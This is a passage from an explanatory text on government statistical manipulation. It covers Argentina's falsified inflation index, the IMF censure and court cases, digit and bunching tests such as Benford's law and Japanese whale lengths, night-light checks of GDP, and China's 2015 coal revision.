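Annual inflation passed 12 percent in 2006, despite subsidies and price controls. Guillermo Moreno, who became the government's secretary for domestic trade, was already pressuring INDEC. La Voz reported that a court later found he had urged its officials, from Easter 2006 at the latest, to give him data protected by statistical secrecy and to change how they compiled the index. Slides by Cavallo (2021), *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, also place the government's attempts to identify the sampled shops before the takeover.

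An INDEC employee told the Buenos Aires Herald that the government had stepped in because it disliked the inflation figure for January 2007 (*Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*). Under the new management, official annual inflation stayed below 9.7 percent throughout 2007. In surveys, the inflation people expected reached 30 percent by the end of that year. INDEC collected its prices only in Greater Buenos Aires, so its index had never covered the rest of the country.

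### Prices from supermarket websites

Cavallo measured prices without relying on INDEC or sending collectors into shops. Between October 2007 and March 2011, software from the Billion Prices Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the price of every product listed on supermarket websites each day. The data covered the largest supermarket chain in Argentina and one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, with about 20,000 products per retailer.

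For Argentina, Cavallo combined these prices using INDEC's own category weights and compared the result with an official index for the same kinds of goods (food, drink and household products). The online prices rose an average of 20.14 percent a year, and the official ones 8.38 percent. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled, while the official index rose 35 percent.

Results from the other four countries show that the method was sound. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official data. In Venezuela, where prices were rising faster than in Argentina, the figures were 27.43 and 29.38 percent. Monthly figures matched less closely, because a single retailer may raise its prices earlier or later than others, but these differences evened out over time.

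Cavallo then tested explanations for Argentina's gap other than manipulation. To check whether the chosen supermarket was unusual, he built another index from a small online shop with richer customers, and its prices also rose much faster than the official index. To check whether INDEC was recording only goods under price controls, he examined 597 products that the supermarket's website had labelled as controlled at some point. Their prices had risen about as fast as the rest. Each control lasted only a few weeks, and shops raised prices sharply afterwards. He also reproduced INDEC's basic food basket, a list of 45 goods used to measure extreme poverty. Its cost rose 91 percent according to the online prices and 31 percent according to INDEC.

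The study covered online goods that made up only about half of the official index by weight, so it could not show changes in rents, bus fares or school fees. Still, the official index as a whole could have been right only if INDEC had an explanation for its food prices, and Cavallo found none.

Although the official rate was much too low, it rose and fell at the same times as the online rate. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking one third of the online inflation rate each day. He suspected that someone was reducing the final total, which only a handful of people saw, because altering thousands of individual prices would have involved many more employees.

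This is plausible, but a good fit does not prove that officials used such a formula. The basic food basket fits the formula less well. In March 2008 farmers blocked roads to protest an export tax, and food prices in the online basket jumped. Under the formula, a third of that jump should have appeared in the official basket, but INDEC's figures hardly moved. Officials may have used different methods for different indices, or changed the method from month to month.

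### Provinces, forecasters and members of Congress

Several provincial governments calculated their own price indices, which differed from INDEC's. Private economists began tracking the prices of small baskets of goods and also found much higher inflation. The government objected that these samples were small and unrepresentative. This was a fair criticism of some of them, but less so of Cavallo's, which covered thousands of products.

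The government also pressured the people who published the figures. In February 2011 several economists received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they continued. Most stopped publishing. Moreno fined the consulting firm of Marco Lavagna, who would later run INDEC, for contradicting the official figures, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*. Seven provinces, which depended heavily on tax revenue sent by the national government, announced that they would no longer publish an index.

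Opposition members of Congress then began publishing a monthly average of private estimates under their own names, because parliamentary immunity protected them from the fines. The average kept the private figures in the news, but readers could not examine the methods of economists who stayed anonymous. For 2012 the government reported inflation of 10.8 percent, while private economists put it at 25.6 percent (MercoPress 2013). Cavallo's software gathered prices remotely, so the government could not interfere with it. His website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), went on publishing price indices until February 2018.

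Another government statistic, the GDP deflator, also contradicted the index. The deflator measures the prices of everything the economy produces, and statisticians use it to remove inflation from growth figures. It moved closely with the consumer price index from 1994 to 2006, but rose much faster from 2007. Cavallo thought the government had allowed this gap because few people follow the deflator, and because a deflator that rose as slowly as the consumer index would have implied real growth of more than 10 percent for several years, which nobody would have believed.

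### What the government gained

Some of Argentina's government bonds paid more when official inflation was higher, so a low figure reduced the interest. On a 100-peso bond linked to prices from October 2007 to March 2011, the government would have owed 135 pesos using Cavallo's official supermarket index and more than 200 using his online one. When prices rise faster than the budget assumes, tax revenue is higher than planned, and economists noted that a low inflation forecast also allowed the government to avoid sharing the excess with the provinces.

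The government may also have wanted a low official rate to restrain wage claims, but it largely failed to do so. Trade unions used the private estimate of 25.6 percent in pay negotiations, and the government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012.

The official index also made the government's record on poverty and growth look better. Using online prices, Cavallo put extreme poverty at 6.69 percent of the population instead of the official 2.5 percent, and total poverty at 25.9 percent instead of 9.9 percent. Using his index as the deflator lowered the estimate of annual growth in early 2011 from about 10 percent to 0.5 percent. He described this growth figure as a rough lower bound, since supermarket prices are a poor measure of the prices of goods such as factory machines.

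But overstating growth could be expensive, because Argentina had issued securities that paid out only if GDP was high enough and growing fast enough. Cavallo considered the financial savings negligible beside the damage to the economy. He thought the government had probably meant to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be temporary, and then found the falsehood harder to admit each year. If he was right, what the government expected to gain or lose in 2007 explains how the practice began better than why it lasted.

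### The IMF's procedure, 2011–2016

In July 2011, four and a half years after the takeover, the IMF found that Argentina had breached its duty to supply accurate data on both the price index and GDP, according to a chronology the Fund later published (IMF, 2016). The Fund excuses members that could not have supplied better data, so the finding implied that Argentina could have. But in its public statements, the Fund called the figures inaccurate and did not accuse anyone of falsifying them.

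In 2010, Argentina and the IMF announced that they would work together on a new index. Cavallo thought that Argentina had agreed to this mainly to avoid sanctions. On 1 February 2012, the IMF's Executive Board expressed regret that the price index had not improved and gave Argentina 180 days to take specific measures. The IMF's managing director had to report on the results by 6 September.

The Board met again on 17 September 2012, found too little progress and expressed its concern, according to the IMF's 2012 statement. This was the last formal warning before the IMF issued a declaration of censure on 1 February 2013. The declaration was the IMF's first censure of a member for inaccurate data, and it set a new deadline of 29 September.

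Argentina announced a new price index the next day. In April an IMF official said that creating an index would not by itself end the censure. Argentina did not adopt the measures by the September deadline. The Board could have moved towards a heavier penalty, but on 9 December 2013 the IMF set another timetable. Argentina had to publish a new national price index and revised GDP estimates by the end of March 2014, and take further steps by the end of September 2014 and the end of February 2015.

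The government launched the national index in early 2014 and revised its GDP figures in March. The censure was still in force when Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. INDEC introduced another new price index in 2016. On 31 August that year the IMF accepted the GDP series as broadly in line with international standards, but wanted more time to see how the new price index performed. It lifted the censure on 9 November.

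### What produced the correction

The change of government seems to have mattered more than the censure. The old government failed to satisfy the IMF in almost three years under censure, while the new one did so in eleven months. Reforming INDEC had been one of Macri's main election promises, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s improved inflation data passes IMF test*, and the IMF's managing director credited the new administration when she announced the decision. Greece's larger deficits also became public after elections.

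The censure had some effect. Argentina announced a new index one day later, and the 2014 revisions followed the Fund's timetable. The censure also left the next government with a list of specific defects to correct and a body that could certify the result. Without that certification, Macri's opponents could have dismissed the new figures as another political intervention.

The Fund had little else to threaten Argentina with. It had repaid its IMF debt in 2006, so losing the right to borrow worried it less than it would have worried a government that needed a loan. Suspending Argentina's voting rights would have been a much more serious step, and each new timetable let the Board put it off. The government had already endured six years of public disbelief at home and was unlikely to change course because of an IMF reprimand.

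### The courts

Criminal responsibility took much longer to settle. El Cronista reported that Moreno presented an earlier ruling in his favour as vindication of INDEC's figures and challenged his critics to a technical debate. At the end of his trial in 2024, the federal prosecutors Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz accused him of a long list of offences, including abusing his authority and, with three INDEC officials, revealing secret data (*Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC*, 2024). They also argued that INDEC's monthly inflation releases from January 2007 onwards were false documents.

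The court convicted Moreno on 7 August 2024 (Todo Jujuy). He received a suspended three-year prison sentence and a six-year ban from public office (Buenos Aires Times). Prosecutors had sought four years in prison and a ten-year ban. The court also convicted Beatriz Paglieri, who had run the price index, and acquitted two former INDEC employees (El Marplatense, *Condenaron a Guillermo Moreno a tres años de prisión por adulterar datos*). In May 2025 a majority of the appeal judges upheld Moreno's conviction, after which only the Supreme Court could review it (Cholila Online, 2025).

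Newspapers generally reported that the court had convicted Moreno of manipulating data. In La Nación's *Tenso cruce entre Guillermo Moreno y Romina Manguel* (2025), he says that the court cleared him of manipulation and convicted him only of abuse of authority and destroying public records. He is right about the names of the offences, and the appeal judges refused the prosecutors' request to add a conviction for false documents. But the abuse included pressing INDEC to change how it compiled the index, so the verdict hardly vindicates the figures. The verdict covers his conduct only up to January 2007, and nobody has been convicted over the false rates that INDEC published in the following years. Argentina still punished officials who had interfered with its statistics, whereas Greece prosecuted the statistician who corrected its figures.

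A separate case in London concerned GDP-linked securities that Argentina had issued in its 2005 and 2010 debt restructurings. In March 2014 Argentina changed the base year for its GDP figures, and it made no payment on the securities for 2013. Four funds that held about 48 percent of the securities sued in 2019. The High Court of Justice ruled for the funds in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), and Argentina had to pay holders €1.33 billion plus interest, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). Argentina lost its appeal in June 2024, by which time the amount owed had reached €1.56 billion, according to Stabroek News (2024).

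Both judgments depended on how to interpret the terms of the securities, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) explains, so neither is a finding that Argentina falsified its GDP. But they show that revising a figure after writing it into a contract can be costly. Argentina changed its GDP series in the month the IMF had set as the deadline for revised estimates, then spent five years in court over what the change meant for one payment.

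### The postponed basket, 2025–2026

The latest dispute is about the index's weights, which INDEC still takes from a 2004–05 household spending survey. With help from the IMF, the institute prepared a new index with weights from a 2017–18 survey. It planned to introduce the new index in mid-2025 and then postponed it to January 2026, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). The table shows the main changes, from Infobae's *Nueva fórmula para medir la inflación* (2026).

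| Category | Current weight (%) | Planned weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, electricity, gas and other fuels | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Transport | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| Communications | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Food and non-alcoholic drinks | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| Clothing and footwear | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Restaurants and hotels | 9.0 | 6.6 |

The weights matter because President Javier Milei's government has been cutting subsidies, which has made electricity, gas and transport prices rise faster than many others. If housing costs rise by 10 percent in a month, food prices rise by 2 percent and other prices stay the same, inflation is about 1.5 percent with the current weights and 1.9 percent with the planned ones.

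Marco Lavagna resigned as head of INDEC on 2 February 2026, eight days before the first release with the new weights was due. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until inflation had fallen more securely, and gave no date. MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) quotes him as saying that the new weights would make "virtually no difference", and reports officials' argument that changing the index while inflation was falling would invite speculation about the fall. The Financial Express' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) reports that an opposition congresswoman called the delay a trick to protect Milei's popularity.

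The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) accused the government of "once again interfering" with official statistics. The comparison with 2007 is fair in one respect, because a minister overrode the statisticians' timetable for a political reason. But INDEC still publishes an index with known weights, and outsiders can recalculate it with different ones.

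Their estimates suggest a much smaller distortion than the earlier one. The consultancy Equilibra calculated that prices rose by 28.1 percent from January to October 2026 with the planned weights, against an official 26.3 percent, according to Río Negro's *El nuevo IPC habría elevado más la inflación de octubre 2026* (2026). Another consultancy, Qualy, put inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent, 15.5 points above the official figure, according to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. That gap means a price level less than 4 percent higher, whereas in Cavallo's study the online price level ended up almost 50 percent above the official one. Even with the old weights, official inflation through October was well above the government's target, since its 2026 budget had assumed only 10.1 percent for the whole year.

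Argentina is now a large borrower from the IMF, and MercoPress reported that updating the index was one of its technical commitments under the loan. In May 2026 the Fund's directors encouraged it to improve the quality and dissemination of its inflation data, according to the IMF's *Argentina Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), and the Board released about $1 billion. In November the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, told the Senate that the current index was "robust" and again gave no date for a new one. He also refused to release INDEC's internal technical reports, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). Infobae had reported that INDEC's tests in 2025 mostly gave results close to the current index, which would support Caputo, but outsiders cannot check this without INDEC's reports.

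## Statistical tests for manipulated data

Cavallo had to collect thousands of prices to contradict Argentina's inflation index. Tests that examine first digits, or look for values clustered next to a legal limit, need only the submitted figures. Other tests compare a reported quantity with something that usually moves with it, such as a country's economic output with the light it gives off at night. These tests are cheap and don't require the reporting government's permission, but they can cast suspicion on honestly reported figures and miss false ones.

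### Why low first digits are more common

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of books of logarithms were more worn than the later ones. People evidently looked up numbers beginning with 1 more often than numbers beginning with 9. The physicist Frank Benford found the same pattern in 1938 in about 20,000 numbers, which included river areas, death rates and street addresses. Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d:

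P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The share is 30.1 percent for 1 and falls to 4.6 percent for 9.

Steady growth is one example of how the pattern arises. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year takes about 7.3 years to reach 200, and its first digit is 1 throughout. Its first digit is 9 for only the 1.1 years it takes to grow from 900 to 1,000. Growing from 100 to 1,000 takes about 24.2 years, so the first digit is 1 for 30.1 percent of the time, as the formula predicts. The cycle then repeats from 1,000. More generally, the law holds when the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly, which is roughly true of many data sets that cover several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It also tends to hold when numbers from many sources are combined. Multiplying every number by the same factor doesn't change the pattern, so an analyst can test a country's accounts in dollars or in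 its own currency.

Benford's law should not hold for numbers confined to a narrow range. Nearly all adults are between one and two metres tall, so their heights in metres begin with 1. Precinct vote counts also span too narrow a range, since precincts seldom have more than a few thousand votes or fewer than several dozen. After the American presidential election of 2020, some people nonetheless claimed fraud because the counts from precincts in Chicago and Milwaukee did not follow the law. Budget deficits expressed as percentages of GDP have the same problem, because most lie within a few points of each other. The underlying amounts of money are more suitable. Prices are also unsuitable, because shops often end them in 99.

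### The same deviation in 200 figures and in 20

Suppose an official invents 200 items of spending. He knows that small first digits are common, but he uses 1 too seldom and 6 and 7 too often. The usual way to measure his deviation from Benford's law is the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For each digit, O is the number of figures observed and E the number that the law leads us to expect.

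| First digit | Benford's law (%) | Expected in 200 | Invented figures | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1 | 60.2 | 40 | 6.78 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 35.2 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 30 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 20 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 20 | 3.26 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 20 | 6.09 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.08 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** | **200** | **19.11** |

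The test has eight degrees of freedom, because the total and any eight of the counts determine the ninth. With eight degrees of freedom, figures that follow Benford's law produce a chi-square above 15.51 only 5 percent of the time. The official's figures have a chi-square of 19.11, so they fail the test.

Suppose the official invents only 20 figures in the same proportions: four beginning with 1, three each with 2 and 3, two each with 4 to 7, and one each with 8 and 9. Every term in the sum shrinks to a tenth, and chi-square falls to 1.91. Honest figures would usually deviate more than that by chance. The test is also unreliable with so few figures, because the expected count is below five for every digit except 1. In these proportions, he would have to invent more than 160 figures before he failed the test.

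Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated how much false data it takes for a set of figures to fail a chi-square test against Benford's law. He took figures that follow the law and replaced some with figures whose first digits were all equally likely. In a set of 100, about 39 percent must be false before the average chi-square reaches the 5 percent threshold. If a quarter are false, the set must contain about 264 figures to reach it. In a set of a million, less than half a percent is enough, so a large data set that is essentially free of manipulation can fail because of a trivial irregularity.

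He proposes that analysts also report the share of false figures that would, on average, produce the deviation they observed. A set of 100 figures with a chi-square of 14 passes the usual test, but its deviation is what one would expect if 34.6 percent of the figures were false. This is a useful warning that a set that passes may still contain many false figures. But the measure depends on how people fake numbers. For the official's 200 invented figures, it gives about 35 percent, although all of them are false, because he imitated the real pattern fairly well.

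Other studies have found that false data often pass statistical tests. In *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis*, Linville had graduate students invent figures and found that common digit tests missed them unless they made up more than about 10 percent of the set. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) simulated a subtler kind of manipulation and applied one of the most powerful existing tests to sets of 200 figures. The test flagged between 1.3 and 3.6 percent of the manipulated sets, compared with the 1 percent of honest sets it would flag by chance. The paper develops new tests for this kind of manipulation.

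### Digit tests on government statistics

Economists began applying Benford's law to national statistics before the Greek crisis. In *The Political Economy of Numbers*, Nye and Moul (2007) found that GDP figures for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed the law well. Some figures from the developing world did not, and Nye and Moul considered the deviations consistent with deliberate manipulation. The deviations were also consistent with weak statistical offices, or with errors in converting the figures into another currency or adjusting them for prices.

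In *Benford's Law and Macroeconomic Data Quality* (2009), the IMF economists Gonzalez-Garcia and Pastor Campos compared the results of digit tests with the IMF's own ratings of how well countries compile their data. They found that most series followed Benford's law and that failures did not reliably match poor ratings. Some failures seemed to result from abrupt changes in the economy. The GDP series of Finland and Japan failed, for example, though the IMF rated both countries' data highly. The economists concluded that a failure is not a reliable sign of poor data, but their comparison can't rule out that digit tests detect lying, because a competent statistical office can also falsify its figures.

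Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do countries falsify economic data strategically?*, looked for false data from the governments with most to gain from lying. They reasoned that a government might hide bad news to stop investors from taking their money out of the country. They used quarterly balance of payments figures, which record a country's transactions with the rest of the world, for 1989 to 2007. The data set as a whole followed Benford's law, as did figures from countries with floating exchange rates and from those with low net foreign debts. Figures from countries with fixed exchange rates did not, nor did those from countries with large net foreign debts or with current account deficits, meaning they spent more abroad than they earned there.

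Poor bookkeeping is a less convincing explanation for this pattern, because the results held when the researchers left out sub-Saharan Africa and countries with weak institutions. They also argued that accounts that miss some transactions should still have normal first digits. But countries do not decide at random whether to fix their exchange rates, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that affect their digits without any manipulation. Countries that adopted the euro also had unusual digits after they joined, but a change in how they compiled their accounts is as plausible an explanation as dishonesty.

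Michalski and Stoltz acknowledged that their method had limits. They wanted at least 1,100 figures in each group, so they had to pool many countries and could not say which country had cheated, in which quarter or by how much. Reporting a deficit of 2.01 billion as 1.99 billion, to make it look smaller, could also disturb the digits without hiding much. And a government could escape detection by changing every item by the same factor. If it cut all its liabilities by a fifth, their first digits would still follow Benford's law.

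The best-known result concerns Greece. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) used Benford's law to test figures that EU governments had sent to Eurostat and that were relevant to the deficit rules. Greece's figures deviated most among the euro states. The article appeared nearly two years after Greece had revised its deficit and more than a year after the European Commission had called some of the misreporting deliberate, so it does not prove, as people sometimes say it does, that Benford's law can catch a government cheating. The test might have helped Eurostat in 2005, but a ranking published after the scandal doesn't show how many honest countries the test would also have flagged.

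Some country must come first in any ranking, even if every government reports honestly. If 27 honest governments reported independent figures, the chance that at least one would fail a 5 percent test is about 75 percent (1 − 0.95²⁷). An analyst who tests all 27 EU members should therefore expect a false alarm.

Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2014), in *Deficit versus social statistics*, tried a better comparison, between EU governments' deficit data and their social security statistics. The EU's deficit procedure doesn't apply to social security statistics, so governments have less reason to manipulate them. In 26 of the 27 member states, the deficit data deviated more from Benford's law than the social security data did. The researchers concluded that governments widely report incorrect deficit data, and that the results were evidence for the effectiveness of Benford's law.

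Comparing two sets of figures from the same country removes some of the differences between countries, but not those between the two kinds of statistics. Even when officials compile both honestly, one may cover a narrower range or follow Benford's law less closely than the other. A result that implicates 26 of 27 governments could mean that nearly all of them were adjusting their deficits, or that deficit data naturally fit the law less well. Telling these apart would require deficit data known to be honest.

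Diekmann and Jann (2010) argued in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection* that a valid digit test must seldom flag honest data and seldom miss manipulated data. They found it very doubtful that Benford's law meets this standard. Few studies of government statistics can measure either error rate, since researchers seldom know for certain which figures are false.

### Whales just over the limit

Benford's law doesn't work for checking whale lengths, because they vary too little. Where there is a legal minimum length, analysts can instead look for bunching, a suspicious surplus of records just over the limit. Until 1972, the minimum for sperm whales caught by factory ships was 11.6 metres. Soviet fleets recorded slightly undersized whales as long enough to be legal, which left this kind of surplus in their data.

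Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, looked for manipulation in the sperm whale lengths that Japan had reported from the Southern Hemisphere. They compared these with true lengths from the Soviet ship *Yuriy Dolgorukiy*, taken from whaling forms that Tormosov had saved. The table shows the lengths for females.

| Length in metres | Japan, 1960–71 | Soviet fleet, 1960–71 | Japan, 1972–79 | Soviet fleet, 1972–75 |
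|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11.1 | 97 | 5,090 | 1,125 | 3,321 |
| 11.1–11.5 | 16 | 293 | 388 | 661 |
| 11.6–12.0 | 5,133 | 129 | 131 | 155 |
| Over 12.0 | 553 | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| **Total** | **5,799** | **5,536** | **1,665** | **4,153** |
| **11.6 or longer** | **98.1%** | **2.8%** | **9.1%** | **4.1%** |

From 1960 to 1971, Japan reported catching 16 female sperm whales in the half-metre below the minimum legal length and 5,133 in the half-metre above it. The Soviet fleet caught more than twice as many just below the limit as just above it.

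Clapham and Ivashchenko considered innocent explanations. Both countries took almost all of their females north of 50 degrees south, in the warmer waters where female sperm whales mainly stay, so the Japanese had not found a separate population of large ones. Soviet crews had not ignored large females either, because their targets rewarded weight. Greater care by Japanese gunners to spare undersized whales is also an unlikely explanation, because they had to judge a whale's length by eye from a moving boat. No gunner could do that accurately enough to achieve the 99.6 percent of legal-sized males that Japan also reported, compared with 75.3 percent in the Soviet figures.

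The fall in the Japanese figure from 98.1 to 9.1 percent after 1971 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had predicted the fall because international observers joined the ships in 1972. But the Commission also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres that year, so crews no longer needed to overstate the length of a 10-metre whale and could legally hunt smaller ones. Honest whalers might also have reported smaller whales after that change, but they would not have reported 88.5 percent of their earlier catch within a single half-metre.

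Clapham and Ivashchenko had found the same pattern in Japan's North Pacific catches in *What's the catch?* (2015). They noted that nobody had produced true records from the Japanese factory ships. The evidence against Japan's coastal whalers is more direct, because retired company staff and biologists had kept the real figures. Kasuya's *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics* (1999) judged the coastal data unreliable for the number of whales as well as their length and sex. For the factory ships, Clapham and Ivashchenko could show that the reported lengths were false, but not whether the fleets had also hidden whales or misreported their sex. They advised scientists not to use the Japanese sperm whale data in population assessments.

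In 1965 the Commission recorded "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the minimum length rule on a large scale, without naming a country. Japan and others were also getting too little oil from each whale for the whale lengths they reported to be true, but the Commission did not act.

Bunching is harder to interpret when people can change the quantity being measured as well as the record of it. A finance minister who expects a deficit of 3.1 percent of GDP can postpone building a road until January and truthfully report 2.9 percent. If several governments did this, their deficits would bunch below 3 percent without any false entries. Whalers couldn't make a whale longer, and the Soviet measurements showed that there were few long whales to choose from. Comparable evidence is seldom available for deficits. Statisticians are still devising tests for manipulated scores. *Manipulation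 testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026), for example, presents one for scores that come in separate steps.

### Night lights and reported growth

Satellites have recorded the earth's lights at night since the early 1990s in a form economists can use. Factories, shops and homes generally use more light as an economy grows, and a statistical office can't alter the images. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) showed how to combine the lights with official growth figures. For countries with poor national accounts, they found that the best estimate gives the two roughly equal weight, so the lights are too imprecise to replace even poor accounts. If the official growth rate is 6 percent and the rate estimated from the lights is 4, the combined estimate would be about 5.

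Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the lights to look for exaggeration. He did not assume that they measure growth exactly. He asked whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP when a country is less democratic. A working paper that he first released in 2017, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, sets out the calculation, which is in essence

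ln(GDP) = β ln(lights) + γA + δ(A × ln(lights)) + country effects + year effects

A measures how autocratic a country is. The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, and the year effects remove changes that affect all of them, such as a new satellite. β is the elasticity in a fully democratic country, roughly the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1 percent. If δ is greater than zero, the elasticity is higher in autocracies. Suppose 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in democracies and 4 percent more in autocracies. Martinez would attribute the extra percentage point to exaggeration, if nothing else about autocracies explains it.

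For the published study he used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and political freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 2 percent expands by 49 percent, but the reported figures would imply 70 percent growth. The earlier version, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, also found overstatement but gave a lower estimate of 15 to 30 percent for the most autocratic countries, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

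The main objection is that autocracies may grow in ways that produce less light, for example by building more heavy industry or bringing electricity to fewer homes. Martinez tested whether the mix of industries, the growth of cities, access to electricity or the quality of statistical offices explained the gap. None of them did, but he couldn't test differences that nobody has measured.

The circumstances in which the gap appears give better support for exaggeration. Martinez found that it was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. Among countries that had received cheap loans and grants from the World Bank because they were poor, it appeared only after their incomes rose above the limit for this aid, when they no longer had a reason to look poor. The gap also appeared in government spending and investment, for which statisticians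 rely on the government's own figures, but not in household consumption, imports or exports, which surveys or trading partners can check. Exaggeration would explain this pattern, whereas a difference in how economies use light would not obviously do so.

The method works best for averages. Martinez concluded that China had substantially exaggerated its growth, while other researchers have used night lights to argue that its national figures understated growth. They disagree because they convert light from the same satellite pictures into output in different ways. A government accused on this basis could fairly cite the study that favours it.

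Martinez also used democracies as the baseline for measuring exaggeration, but democracies may exaggerate too, which would make autocracies look more accurate than they are. A working paper co-written by Ho Fai Chan of Queensland University of Technology used night lights to check democracies' growth figures. When a democracy overstated growth by about 1 percent, support for its governing party later rose by about 0.5 percent.

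### What a failed test justifies

If few governments falsify their figures, many of those flagged by even a fairly good test will be honest. Suppose that 10 of 100 governments falsify their figures, and that a test detects 4 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag four or five honest governments along with the four dishonest ones, and miss the other six. An international body that punished every government on the list would be wrong about half the time. If it instead used the list to decide which accounts to examine first, about half the accounts it examined would be false, compared with a tenth if it chose at random.

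A failed digit test shows that a set of figures is unusual, but gives little idea of which ones are wrong or whether they are too high or too low. Bunching identifies the rule that people were probably evading and the entries they are likely to have changed. It can also justify discarding the data if there is a true distribution to compare it with, as there was for the Japanese whale lengths. Night lights can suggest roughly how much a group of countries exaggerates, but a single country can always answer that its economy is different.

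Identifying who changed a figure takes other evidence, such as emails, as it did in Greece. A careful falsifier who knows about a test can also prepare for it, as Soviet inspectors did by leaving a few offences in their records. Anyone with a spreadsheet can now generate figures that follow Benford's law.

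## China's coal revision of 2015

In 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its figure for the country's 2012 coal use from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes, an increase of almost 17 percent. It also revised its figures back to 2000. The extra coal for 2012 equaled more than 70 percent of what the United States used in a year, according to AFP's *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015). Greece and Argentina made their main corrections after elections brought in new governments. China's correction came without a change of government, and the bureau based it on its own census.

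The new figures came out in stages. Some appeared in May 2015 in the *China Statistical Abstract*, a yearly summary, which gave no specific reasons for the change. The bureau's energy yearbook followed on 1 August. On 16 September the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) published a specialist account, *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). The world's press took up the story only after the New York Times put it on its front page on 3 November, shortly before governments met in Paris to negotiate a climate agreement. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* pointed out that some of the data had been public since May.

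### Tonnes, energy and carbon dioxide

EIA put the increase at up to 14 percent, while newspapers reported 17 percent. The newspapers measured coal by weight, but EIA used energy content because the May abstract did not give weights. Chinese statisticians express energy in tonnes of coal equivalent, each equal to 29.3 gigajoules. A tonne of ordinary Chinese coal contains roughly 20.6 gigajoules, so it counts as about 0.7 tonnes of coal equivalent.

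The percentage for carbon dioxide, a third quantity, differs from the other two. The table combines figures for 2013 from *Uncertainties around reductions in China’s coal use and CO2 emissions*, by Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, and from Dialogue Earth's *China’s coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016). All the figures come from researchers at CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute.

| Quantity, 2013 | Increase | Percent |
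|---|---|---|
| Coal by weight | Almost 600 million tonnes | 16 |
| Coal by energy content | About 340 million tonnes of coal equivalent | 13.6 |
| Carbon dioxide from all fossil fuels | 925 million tonnes | 11.2 |

The carbon dioxide total rose by the smallest percentage because it includes emissions from oil and gas, whose figures hardly changed. Estimates of the extra emissions vary with the method and the year. *The consistency of China's energy statistics and its implications for climate policy* puts them at 594 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2012, which is easy to confuse with the 590 million tonnes of extra coal.

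No single rate converts the whole revision from weight to energy. The revision raised the figure for coal use in 2013 by more in weight than in energy. But for 2000–2012 as a whole, it raised the figure by 7 percent in weight and 11 percent in energy, according to a Bloomberg New Energy Finance analysis summarised by NRDC, an American environmental group.

Confusing the weight of coal with its energy content had already produced a false headline about China's emissions. In February 2015 the bureau announced that coal use had fallen by 2.9 percent in 2014. The International Energy Agency (IEA) used this figure to estimate that China's carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 1.5 percent. But the 2.9 percent was a fall in weight. Later data showed that the energy in the coal had stayed the same, because the average tonne contained more energy. Korsbakken and his colleagues estimated that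 emissions had risen by 0.8 percent, and after two more revisions the estimated rise was 0.5 percent.

### The firms that routine reporting missed

Large Chinese companies report their energy use throughout the year. The bureau estimates smaller companies' use from occasional samples and by extrapolating from the large companies, which may use energy quite differently. Some companies report to the bureau and others to local authorities, whose standards and forms can differ.

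Every five years China holds an economic census in which every company is supposed to report a full year's data in a standard format. The third census covered 2013, and the bureau said it had captured small and medium-sized firms better. Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, told AFP that the official statistics had never included many coal users at county level and below.

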